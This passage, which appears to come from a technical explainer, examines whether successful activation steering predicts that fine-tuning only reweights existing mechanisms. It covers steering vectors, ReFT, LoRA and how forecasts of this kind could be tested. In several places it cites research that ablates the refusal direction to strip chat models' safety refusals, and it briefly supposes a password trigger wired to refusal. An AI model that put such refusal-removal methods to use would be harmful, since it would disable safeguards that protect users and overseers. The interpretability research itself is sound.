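# Does successful activation steering predict that fine-tuning will only reweight existing mechanisms?

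## What steering and fine-tuning change inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can change how a trained model behaves by fine-tuning it or by steering its activations. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, which changes its weights (the numbers that define the network). Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text. Either technique can, for example, make a model answer more briefly or stop it from refusing requests.

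Steering takes far less compute than fine-tuning, so it would be useful if it could predict what fine-tuning will do. If a small edit to the activations already produces a behaviour, fine-tuning for that behaviour might only make the same edit permanent. But fine-tuning may also build a mechanism the original model never had, and in that case the prediction would be wrong. No published study appears to have tested such predictions over a range of behaviours, so the evidence is indirect. Judging it requires knowing fairly exactly what each technique changes.

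### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Much steering research relies on the description of this process by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. With h for the vector at the start of a layer, the two steps are

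h′ = h + Attn(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ is what the next layer receives. Since layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. This is why an edit at one layer can have effects many layers later.

The activation vector h has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Individual entries need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in activation space. For a direction d, the dot product d·h measures how strongly h points along d.

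The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a review that treats steering as a form of model adaptation, relies on the weaker assumption that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for edits to work in practice. One known exception to the hypothesis, cited in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), is the days of the week, which language models can represent as a circle.

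Activation steering can change only how active a direction is on a given input. Fine-tuning can change that too, and it can also change the later layers and therefore what they do with the direction.

### What each edit can reach

The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at some layer:

h → h + αv

The steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it shifts all activations in the same direction by the same amount. The later layers then process the result with their original weights.

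There are two common ways to find v. A contrastive vector is a difference between two averages:

v = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a vector that makes chat models refuse requests. They computed a candidate vector at every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on a small validation set. So even the "training-free" method involves a small search.

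A trained vector is learned by gradient descent on a loss or reward, with the rest of the model frozen. Bias-only tuning, a closely related method, trains only the constant vectors that layers add to their outputs. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used it as one of its baselines.

When steering is used to predict the effects of fine-tuning, it matters how the vector was obtained. A contrastive vector from the original model captures a difference that the model already represents between two sets of texts. A trained vector shows only that some change to the activations at one layer makes later layers produce the behaviour, and the original model may never produce such a change itself.

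Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one:

h → h − d(d·h)

Arditi and colleagues apply ablation at every layer and every token, so nothing downstream receives a signal along d. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a direction, but it cannot introduce anything. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW builds the same effect permanently into the weights. Flipping the sign of the ablation gives amplification, h + a·d(d·h), where a sets the strength. As Glass and colleagues point out, amplification only scales a component already present, so it cannot induce a feature on an input where that component is zero. They also note that no weight matrix can absorb the plain steering vector, because the vector is the same for every input. A bias vector could hold it, in models that have biases.

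Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, sits between steering and training. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it as a family of small trained edits to the activations of a frozen model. The main version is

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix whose r rows are perpendicular unit vectors, so it picks out r directions. Rh gives the current coordinates of h along those directions, and Wh + b gives the new ones. Rᵀ converts the difference into a change to h that leaves everything outside those directions as it was. W is part of the edit and separate from the model's own weights. The edit acts only at selected layers and token positions, and gradient descent sets R, W and b.

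The earlier edits are special cases of ReFT. With W = R, the formula reduces to h + Rᵀb, which is a steering vector. With r = 1 and both W and b at zero, it is directional ablation at one layer. With r = 1, W = (1 + a)R and b = 0, it is amplification. But W can also read from directions quite different from those in R, so a ReFT edit can create a link such as "when the user has stated an opinion, activate agreement", even if the original model had no such link. Success with ReFT is therefore weaker evidence about what the original model already contained than success with a single constant vector. ReFT cannot change how the later layers respond to the edited stream.

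LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does edit the weights. Hu and colleagues freeze a weight matrix W and train a correction to it:

W → W + BA

LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix W. If W has m rows and k columns, B is m × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than m or k. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + BAx, so A selects r features of the input and B determines what the layer adds to its output in response to each. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. LoRA can change both which features a layer responds to and how it responds, which no steering vector can do. The rank limits LoRA to r new input-output links per matrix. Full fine-tuning doesn't have that limit and can change every weight.

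For small changes, editing the weights and editing the activations can approximate each other, but they are different kinds of change. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a toy case. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is the layer's own contribution. Tuning the output weights of F rescales F(x) but not x, while a linear edit after the layer rescales the whole sum. If x and F(x) lie along the same line, neither method can rescale the two terms independently.

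### Reweighting, repurposing and new mechanisms

Suppose fine-tuning has worked and the model now shows the behaviour. Three outcomes are possible inside it.

In reweighting, fine-tuning makes an existing direction more or less active, and later layers use it as before. The idea goes back at least to the LoRA paper, in which Hu and colleagues compared a learned rank-4 update with the GPT-3 weight matrix it modified. The update mostly amplified directions that the matrix already contained but did not emphasise, by a factor of about 21.5. They measured only one matrix in one layer, and suggested only that the finding might hold more generally. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied a similar question for whole circuits. It identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box, then evaluated the same set of heads in three fine-tuned models.

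Many chat models abandon a correct answer for B when told "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this largely to a few attention heads that exist before any assistant training. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none with such hints, was enough to make these heads influence its answers in chat format. They also computed the activation shift (the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same input) at one layer and added the resulting direction to the base model. The base model then gave the hinted wrong answer on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction did not raise the rate.

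This is close to a textbook case of reweighting, with two reservations. Without hints, the shifted base model got 40% of the questions right, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. And the direction came from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so nobody could have used it to predict the result of that fine-tuning.

Repurposing means that fine-tuning keeps an existing direction but changes how later layers respond to it. For example, reasoning models often backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B over reasoning traces and computed a contrastive vector from its activations shortly before backtracking. Adding this vector to a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B reliably induced backtracking, but adding it to the base model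 did not. A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity about 0.74) and also failed to induce backtracking in the base model. Fine-tuning therefore created a new response to a direction that already existed. That direction is probably only part of what triggers backtracking, since it is also active in many places where no backtracking follows.

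A new mechanism produces the behaviour through directions or computations that the original model did not have. *TuCo* (2025) idealises the original model as a sum of circuits, each adding its output to the residual stream, and fine-tuning as the addition of further circuits. The cleanest example is a theorem in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), which shows that fine-tuning a very small network can produce a new neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while the old neurons stay intact. For language models, Hu and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the new task is in a language that pretraining did not cover, and they would not expect a small rank r to suffice for it.

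A single training run may involve more than one kind of change. While learning one behaviour, a model could strengthen one existing direction and change how it responds to another.

### The steering forecast

The forecast is that if steering the original model produces a behaviour, fine-tuning that model for the behaviour will only reweight existing mechanisms. In a more specific version, fine-tuning will make the steered direction itself more or less active, and later layers will respond to it as they did before. The forecast does not cover cases where steering fails, as it did for backtracking in the base model.

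Successful steering gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning will only reweight existing mechanisms, because a steering vector contains so little. The same vector is added on every prompt, so everything specific to the prompt has to come from the frozen model. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector while a chat model was answering a harmless question about the benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga poses can strain the body. The vector contained nothing about yoga, so the model already had a mechanism for composing a refusal to fit the question. If so, fine-tuning only has to activate that mechanism. Gradient descent starts from the original weights, and a small change that activates an existing mechanism seems easier to find than one that rebuilds it.

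That last step is a guess about what training tends to do, so the forecast is best used as a baseline. It needs a few hundred prompts and some forward passes, but no training run. A more elaborate method for predicting the internal effects of fine-tuning should have to outperform it.

One candidate is the method in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026). It fine-tunes the model briefly on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and extrapolates from that small step to estimate which neurons or components will matter after training. The paper argues that inspecting the original model points to the wrong parts when a task is entirely novel, because the model has no mechanism for it yet. This is a fair objection to inspection in general, but it is weaker against the steering forecast, which applies only where the original model can already be pushed into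 the behaviour. The method also predicts only which parts will matter, not whether they will work in an old way or a new one.

Successful steering may not predict what fine-tuning will change, because steering may work through a path that the model does not use on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when the model did the task from proper examples. When scaled down to that typical length, they had little effect. The researchers chose these two settings because steering was strong there, so the ratios may not be typical. But vectors that long could be forcing the output through such a path, in which case their success gives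 little reason to expect fine-tuning to use it.

Fine-tuning may also change a behaviour through a different mechanism from the steered one, even when the steered one is real. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose back to 61% on average, but fine-tuning barely restored the deleted direction. Across all their experiments, which also covered a second behaviour and a second training method, it reversed an average of only 0.4% of the weight edit. Because the usual direction was removed before fine-tuning, the result shows that training can produce refusal through another mechanism, but not how often it would do so with the original direction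 still in place.

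## How to tell whether the forecast was right

To test the steering forecast, researchers need to define successful steering and reweighting strictly enough that the forecast could fail. If any change in the output counts as successful steering and any overlap in direction counts as reweighting, the forecast will appear right almost regardless of what happens inside the model. Researchers should also set the thresholds before training, because a cosine similarity of 0.3 can look high or low depending on the result they expected.

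### When steering counts as a success

The simplest measure of steering's success is its average effect on held-out prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each test question offered one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not, such as $10 now or $100 in a week for short-sightedness. The effect size was the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Braun computed each contrastive vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average the vectors shifted the model toward the matching answer, but on about a third of the test questions they shifted it away. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector that has the opposite effect on half the questions doesn't control the behaviour,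 even if its average effect is positive. A criterion for success should therefore require a minimum average effect and cap the share of reversals.

The gap between two logits can also widen without changing what the model writes, or while its writing becomes incoherent. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates 1.4 million complete answers from three small models steered toward 150 concepts at many strengths. An answer succeeded only if it responded coherently to the prompt and showed the concept, and the researchers excluded prompts where the model already showed the concept without steering. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because the strongest vectors produced incoherent text, such as a long row of emojis for the concept "contains emojis". Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method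 of finding the vector. These averages understate what a well-tuned vector can do because they include many badly chosen strengths, but picking the best strength separately for every test prompt would overstate it. A fair test picks the strength on one set of prompts and reports the success rate on another.

Even held-out prompts are a weak test if they closely resemble the training prompts. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compared a steering vector trained on a numerical task with a model fine-tuned on the same task. On 3,000 whole-number inputs, the two performed about equally well. On inputs between the whole numbers, the fine-tuned model generalised much better, while the vector did worse than always guessing the average training answer. Someone who tested only whole numbers would have had reason to think the vector had captured what fine-tuning taught. Two edits that generalise so differently probably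 don't use the same mechanism.

A large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's output, so a steering vector should also have a larger effect than other vectors of equal norm. Random vectors alone can be too weak a test. Shih and colleagues ran such comparisons on the two very long vectors described earlier. In Llama, the translation vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the four comparison vectors reached 0.085 at most. In Qwen, the past-tense vector scored 0.544 and a random vector scored 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the past-tense vector.

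### What makes a concept steerable

Some concepts pass tests like these and others fail at every steering strength. Measurements on the original model predict fairly well which will pass. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer to get the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia, or hot or cold. For each family, Billa recorded how often the logit lens gave the right answer at its best layer and how far a contrastive vector could raise the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

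Billa also trained a small neural network to extract the answer from the activations, and uses it to distinguish three regimes:

- If even the network fails, the layer does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method should work there.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that a contrastive vector cannot push toward the output.
- If the logit lens succeeds as well, contrastive steering should work.

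Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" illustrate the middle regime. In Gemma-2-2B, the network could read the next item with about 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens had zero accuracy before layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

The headline correlations are high partly because many concepts have a logit-lens score near zero and hardly steer at all. Among families scoring above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Across families that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

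Billa's explanation for the correlation also weakens steering as evidence for the forecast. Billa proposes that a vector works when the output matrix turns it into a high score for the target word. Steering of that kind nearly writes the answer directly and bypasses most of the model's own processing.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies steering with function vectors, which researchers extract from prompts containing worked examples of a task. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering success correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the model's accuracy without steering or examples. If steering success does predict reweighting, the reason could therefore be that both follow from existing competence. A model that can already do a task may need only reweighting, whether or not anyone can steer it. The unsteered model's accuracy, which is easier to measure, might then predict reweighting just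 as well.

For broader behaviours, the best predictor so far is how cleanly the two sets of activations behind a contrastive vector separate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of h with the behaviour + variance of h without it)

Here v is the contrastive vector, h is the activation, and each variance is summed over all dimensions. Over 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in six models. The pooled correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Using a related measure, Braun similarly found that steering had larger effects and reversed fewer answers when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way. Both studies are correlational and rely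 on multiple-choice questions, so neither establishes that good separation produces good free-form text.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which the true direction for the behaviour was known. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the contrastive vector recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). If real models are similar, steering can fail because the vector is a poor estimate of a direction that the model does have. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a large gap between vectors extracted from activations and trained vectors. On nine behaviours in 18 models, the best of three extraction methods scored 0.17, while trained vectors, one per layer, scored 0.68. For simple rules such as copying the input or returning its last word, the scores were 0.10 and 0.87. A test that used only extracted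 vectors would therefore class these behaviours as not steerable, even though trained vectors can clearly steer them.

Counting trained vectors as steering would fix that problem, but trained vectors can store new information as well as activate old mechanisms. They scored 0.83 on two of the nine behaviours, a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary entries, which the models could only have learned from the new data. A test of steerability that uses trained vectors is therefore too lenient, while one that uses contrastive vectors is too strict, so it makes sense to score the forecast once with each.

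### When fine-tuning counts as reweighting

After fine-tuning, the cheapest check is to compare the activation shift with the steering vector. Let Δ be the shift averaged over a set of prompts, and d the unit vector along v. Then

cosine = (d·Δ) / ‖Δ‖

share of squared norm along d = (d·Δ)² / ‖Δ‖² = cosine²

Suppose Δ has norm 10 and its projection on the steering direction, d·Δ, is 6. The cosine is then 0.6, and 36% of the squared norm lies along d. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so 0.6 is far above chance. But the part of the shift perpendicular to d has norm √(100 − 36) = 8, which is larger than the part along d. Researchers could therefore report the same result as strong agreement, by comparing the cosine with chance, or as a minority effect, by comparing the two parts of the shift, without making an arithmetic error.

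The cosine expected between random directions is also too low a baseline, because fine-tuning on any data tends to move activations in some shared directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides a better one. The researchers fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a copy of the same model whose prompt told it to love a particular animal. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference, although the sequences contained no mention of animals, and their activation shift came to align closely with the vector for that animal. When the number sequences came from a neutrally prompted copy, the shift had a cosine of about 0.1 with the same vectors. In the invented example, 0.6 would still be well above that control, but 0.12 would not be, even though it is more than seven times the random figure.

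A cosine also ignores length, so the projection should be compared with the strength that steering needed. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by 6 units along d and 8 units perpendicular to it, which gives a cosine of 0.6. If steering the original model takes a push of 5 along d, the projection of 6 is enough to explain the behaviour, and the other 8 units may be side effects of training. If steering takes a push of 30, the same projection explains little of the behaviour, although the cosine is still 0.6.

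Cosines can mislead in both directions. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average, and mostly on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, so some of them may have worked in different ways. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which one model's vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no effect on behaviour. Later layers also transform whatever an earlier layer adds. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measures this by running the model with and without an early vector and recording the difference at a later layer. That difference, rather than v, is the right thing to compare with a shift measured at the later layer.

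The share of squared norm can mislead because it weights every direction equally, while the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies components that hold only 1–5% of a contrastive vector's squared norm but to which the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive. Removing them improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, even though the vector's cosine with the original stayed above 0.974. Gröger and colleagues found that the content of the remainder also matters. On four traits, such as answering in French, they rotated a trained vector while keeping its length fixed. The effect halved at 44 degrees (cosine 0.72) when they rotated it toward a random direction, but at only 26 degrees (cosine 0.90) when they rotated it toward the vector for a different trait.

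An activation shift that is similar across inputs isn't by itself evidence of reweighting. Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's activation shift into its mean over all inputs and a part that varies with the input. The mean held 83% of the squared norm on 17 tasks and 71% on the nine behaviours. These percentages measure how uniform the shift is, not whether it lies along a steering vector. Much of the uniformity doesn't come from learning. After training on the tasks, the shift for each input had a cosine of 0.91 with the mean shift, but random LoRA weights gave 0.84. Averaging can also hide reweighting. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse only a narrow class of requests, the mean shift over ordinary prompts will be small, so the prompts must include cases where the behaviour appears.

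Directions alone cannot settle the question, so researchers also intervene on activations. One intervention adds the activation shift from fine-tuning to the original model. If the behaviour appears, the original model's later layers could already turn that shift into the behaviour. Blank and colleagues added the mean shift, which greatly increased the animal preference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a similar test to check whether a capability was already latent, steering the original model with directions found by comparing it with the fine-tuned one. A positive result doesn't show that the steering vector was responsible, because the shift also contains everything else that training changed. Adding the part along d and the perpendicular part separately is more informative. The shift must also be added at an early enough layer. By the last layer, the fine-tuned model has already computed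 its answer, so copying its activations there would reproduce any behaviour, even if the mechanism behind it were entirely new.

The reverse intervention removes the direction from the fine-tuned model. Full directional ablation is crude because it also deletes whatever the original model had along d. Blank and colleagues instead replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the shift with the original model's value, which undoes only the change made by training. This removed more than half of the acquired preference. When the behaviour survives removal, the conclusion is less clear, because the model may have a second way to produce it. Gröger and colleagues found that the mean part of a LoRA update alone kept 85% of the gain on the tasks, while the update without its mean part kept 61%, so either part could produce most of the gain. Two other ways of removing the mean kept 84% and 75%,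 which shows that the estimate depended heavily on the method of removal.

The remaining check is whether later layers still respond to the direction as they did before fine-tuning. The direct test is to add v at several strengths to both models and compare the responses. A fair comparison requires first resetting the fine-tuned model's component along d to the original level, because otherwise that model starts closer to the behaviour and needs a smaller push to produce it. A much stronger response in the fine-tuned model after the reset would suggest repurposing. Matching responses would not show what activates the direction. Fine-tuning could build an entirely new detector, such as one for a password, and connect it to an old refusal direction. Every test on the later layers would then indicate reweighting, although part of the mechanism is new.

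No single measure is enough, so the rule has to combine several. Fine-tuning could count as reweighting if adding the part of the shift along d to the original model produces at least half of the behavioural change, undoing that part in the fine-tuned model removes at least half of the change, and both models respond similarly to v. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance is better than choosing it after seeing the results.

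### Scoring the forecast over many behaviours

With both definitions in place, every behaviour falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reweighting | Repurposing or new mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Not steerable | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The forecast covers only the steerable behaviours, and it is right for 26 of those 30, or 87%. The base rate is already 80%, since fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms for 32 of the 40 behaviours. One can test whether steering adds information by extending the forecast to both rows, predicting reweighting when steering works and something else when it fails. This rule is right for 26 + 4 = 30 of the 40 behaviours, or 75%, which is lower than the 80% achieved by always predicting reweighting without any steering experiment.

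Steering is still informative in this example, since reweighting occurs in 87% of the steerable cases and 60% of the others. The yes-or-no rule doesn't make good use of this difference, because reweighting is the better guess in both rows, but probability forecasts would. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always forecasting 80% scores 0.160, while forecasting 87% or 60% depending on the row scores 0.147. Steering therefore helps a little, though a proper test would take the percentages from one set of behaviours and score them on another. Forty behaviours would also be too few to settle the matter, because a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 9% of the time even if steering success had no connection with reweighting.

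The bottom row is the hardest to fill, because researchers have little reason to study fine-tuning after a steering experiment fails. The backtracking result belongs there, since steering failed in the base model and fine-tuning repurposed a direction. Without more such cases, a high score in the top row might only mean that fine-tuning usually reweights existing mechanisms, whether or not steering works.

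No published study appears to have filled in this table. The closest is an experiment by Blank and colleagues on preferences for 16 animals. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, how often steering produced a preference predicted how strongly fine-tuning on number sequences instilled it (rank correlation 0.752). Fine-tuning instilled none of the four preferences that steering could not produce at all. Steering readily produced a preference for peacocks, but fine-tuning took ten passes through the data to instil it instead of two. The experiment covers both steerable and non-steerable preferences, but it measured only whether the model learned each one, not how. The training data also came from a model whose prompt acted much like the steering vector, so some agreement between steering and fine-tuning was built into the experiment. The 16 preferences are also so similar that they are closer to one behaviour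 than to 16 separate ones.

Gröger and colleagues tried to make checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, trained constant vectors produced only 7 or 8 of them, while LoRA produced at least 40. The mean part of the LoRA update produced none by itself. After 105 billion tokens, trained vectors produced 38 to 41, and the mean part of LoRA alone produced 37 to 40. So LoRA came to rely on a constant shift at about the stage when constant vectors began to work, as the forecast predicts in both rows. Some agreement is expected, because both measurements test whether some constant shift can produce the behaviour. For 24 pairs of rule and model, Gröger and colleagues also used the base model to predict, before any training, whether a constant shift would be enough. This predicts steerability, so it would help to sort behaviours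 into the rows of the table but not the columns.

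## Theory: when a weight update acts like an added vector

Nobody has filled in that table, so the case for the steering forecast rests partly on mathematics. Small weight updates are nearly equivalent to small activation edits, which is one reason to expect fine-tuning to do what steering did. But this near-equivalence mostly concerns edits that depend on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input.

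### Small changes to a gated MLP

Adila and colleagues worked out the equivalence for the gated MLP, the kind found in most current language models. A gated MLP multiplies its input h by two matrices, W_g and W_u, and applies a nonlinear function φ to the first result. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙) to get a hidden vector m, which a third matrix, W_d, turns into the output:

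m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

GLU(h) = W_d m

Steering before the MLP changes h by a small amount Δh. To first order (ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the change), the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning leaves h alone and changes the three matrices, so the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ (ΔW_g)h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u)h]

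The two brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h. A single Δh can rarely satisfy both equations exactly, because m usually has several times as many entries as h. So the match is usually only approximate, even for tiny changes.

The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in steering before the MLP. If W_d writes nothing along some direction of the residual stream, no change to the MLP's input will make it write there, but a change to W_d can. Steering after the MLP can add (ΔW_d)m directly.

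The steering edit that matches a weight change also depends on the input. Suppose the weights are single numbers, with W_g = 1, W_u = 2 and W_d = 3, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output is then 6h² for positive h. At h = 1, adding 0.1 to the input raises the output by 1.2 to first order (the exact figure is 1.26), and adding 0.6 to W_d also raises it by 1.2. At h = 2, the same steering edit adds 2.4 to first order, while the same weight change adds 4.8. To match the weight change at both inputs, the edit would have to be 0.1h instead of a constant 0.1.

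### The oracle and the best place to edit

To compare places where an edit could act, Adila and colleagues define an oracle, the edit that exactly reproduces the fine-tuned model's activation at a layer:

δh_oracle = h_fine-tuned − h_original

The oracle edit is the activation shift on a single input, before any averaging. Every fine-tuned model has such an edit, including one with an entirely new mechanism, so its existence is no evidence of reweighting. The relevant test is whether a simple rule can compute the edit from the original activation, h. The simplest rule is a fixed vector, followed by a linear function of h. Some oracle edits can't be computed from h alone. For example, fine-tuning might make attention bring in a name from earlier in the text. If h at the current token contains no trace of that name, no function of h can supply it.

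Adila and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream after the whole layer, or block, when it already includes the incoming activation, the attention output and the MLP output. An edit computed from the MLP's output alone ignores the other two. In a small Llama model, the norm of the MLP's output was only 40–70% of the norm of the whole block's output. That ratio measures how much the MLP contributes to the stream, but how much of fine-tuning's effect passes through the MLP would be more relevant.

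Their Theorem 3.1 gives the cost of moving an edit from one place to the other. Take any linear edit that uses only the MLP's output, apply it to a set of tokens, and find the linear edit of the full stream that imitates it best. The relative squared error is

error = Σᵢ (share of the target edit's squared norm in component i) × sin²θᵢ

Each component is a pattern of variation across the tokens, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the patterns that a linear function of the full stream can produce. If 90% of the squared norm is at 0° and 10% is at 60°, the error is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. The angles tend to be small when tokens with similar MLP outputs are also similar in the full stream. The theorem compares two ways of steering, so it is useful for choosing where to steer, but it does not by itself connect steering with fine-tuning.

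For a fixed vector, the choice makes no difference in a standard transformer layer, because adding v to the MLP's output and adding v after the block give the same sum. The advantage of the later position belongs to edits that read the stream, such as the adapters that Adila and colleagues train:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

Here W₁ measures a few features of the activation and W₂ determines what to add in response. The adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, compared with 1.7 to 4.7 points for a version with one fixed vector per layer. As with ReFT, the success of such an adapter is weaker evidence about what the original model contained.

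### What each method can and cannot express

Steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions even when edits depend on the input. In the earlier toy case, neither method could rescale x and F(x) independently. Proposition 4.1 in the same paper extends this case to a layer that outputs x + W₂F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. It shows that fine-tuning W₂ and adding a linear edit after the layer can together produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

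In the paper's two-dimensional example, the layer outputs (x + F(x), 0), where F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The original output is (4, 0) at x = 2 and (−2, 0) at x = −2. The table lists four possible training targets and which methods can reach each one for every x.

| Target | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 | Fine-tuning W₂ | Linear edit | Both | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
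| Copy F(x) into the second coordinate | (4, 2) | (−2, 0) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Double the whole output | (8, 0) | (−4, 0) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double x but not F(x) | (6, 0) | (−4, 0) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Add 1 to the first coordinate | (5, 0) | (−1, 0) | No | No | No | Yes |

For the first target, the linear edit would have to turn 4 into 2 and −2 into 0, and no single factor does both. Fine-tuning W₂ cannot reach the second target because F(−2) is 0, so reweighting F changes nothing at x = −2. In the last row, the matrix edits fail at x = 0 because x and F(x) are both zero there, and no matrix can turn zero into 1.

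Real models are less constrained than this because fine-tuning can also change the inside of F and every other layer. Their activations also have thousands of dimensions, so x and F(x) usually point in different directions and a linear edit can separate them. But the second row is a reason for caution about the steering forecast, because steering can reach a target that fine-tuning the same layer's output weights cannot. Fine-tuning would then have to produce the behaviour by changing other weights.

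### Rank-one LoRA as a gated steering vector

A weight matrix can imitate a fixed vector if part of its input stays nearly constant. The simplest case is LoRA with rank 1, where B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The update then adds

BAx = b(a·x)

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, describe this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The direction is always b, and a·x sets the strength. Higher-rank LoRA is a sum of such terms, which *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets as several conditional steering vectors at once.

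Suppose a·x is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three tokens. The mean update is then b, which accounts for 99% of the squared norm. Adding b to every token would be wrong by at most a tenth of b's length. Now suppose a·x is 5 on one token in a hundred, such as a password, and 0 on the others. The mean update is then only 0.05b and accounts for 1% of the squared norm. Adding it to every token would give the password token a hundredth of its actual update.

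Steering can succeed in both cases. Adding 5b to every token would produce the password behaviour, even though the trained update is almost entirely conditional. Successful steering gives no evidence about whether the password detector is new.

### Why gradient descent may produce a constant shift

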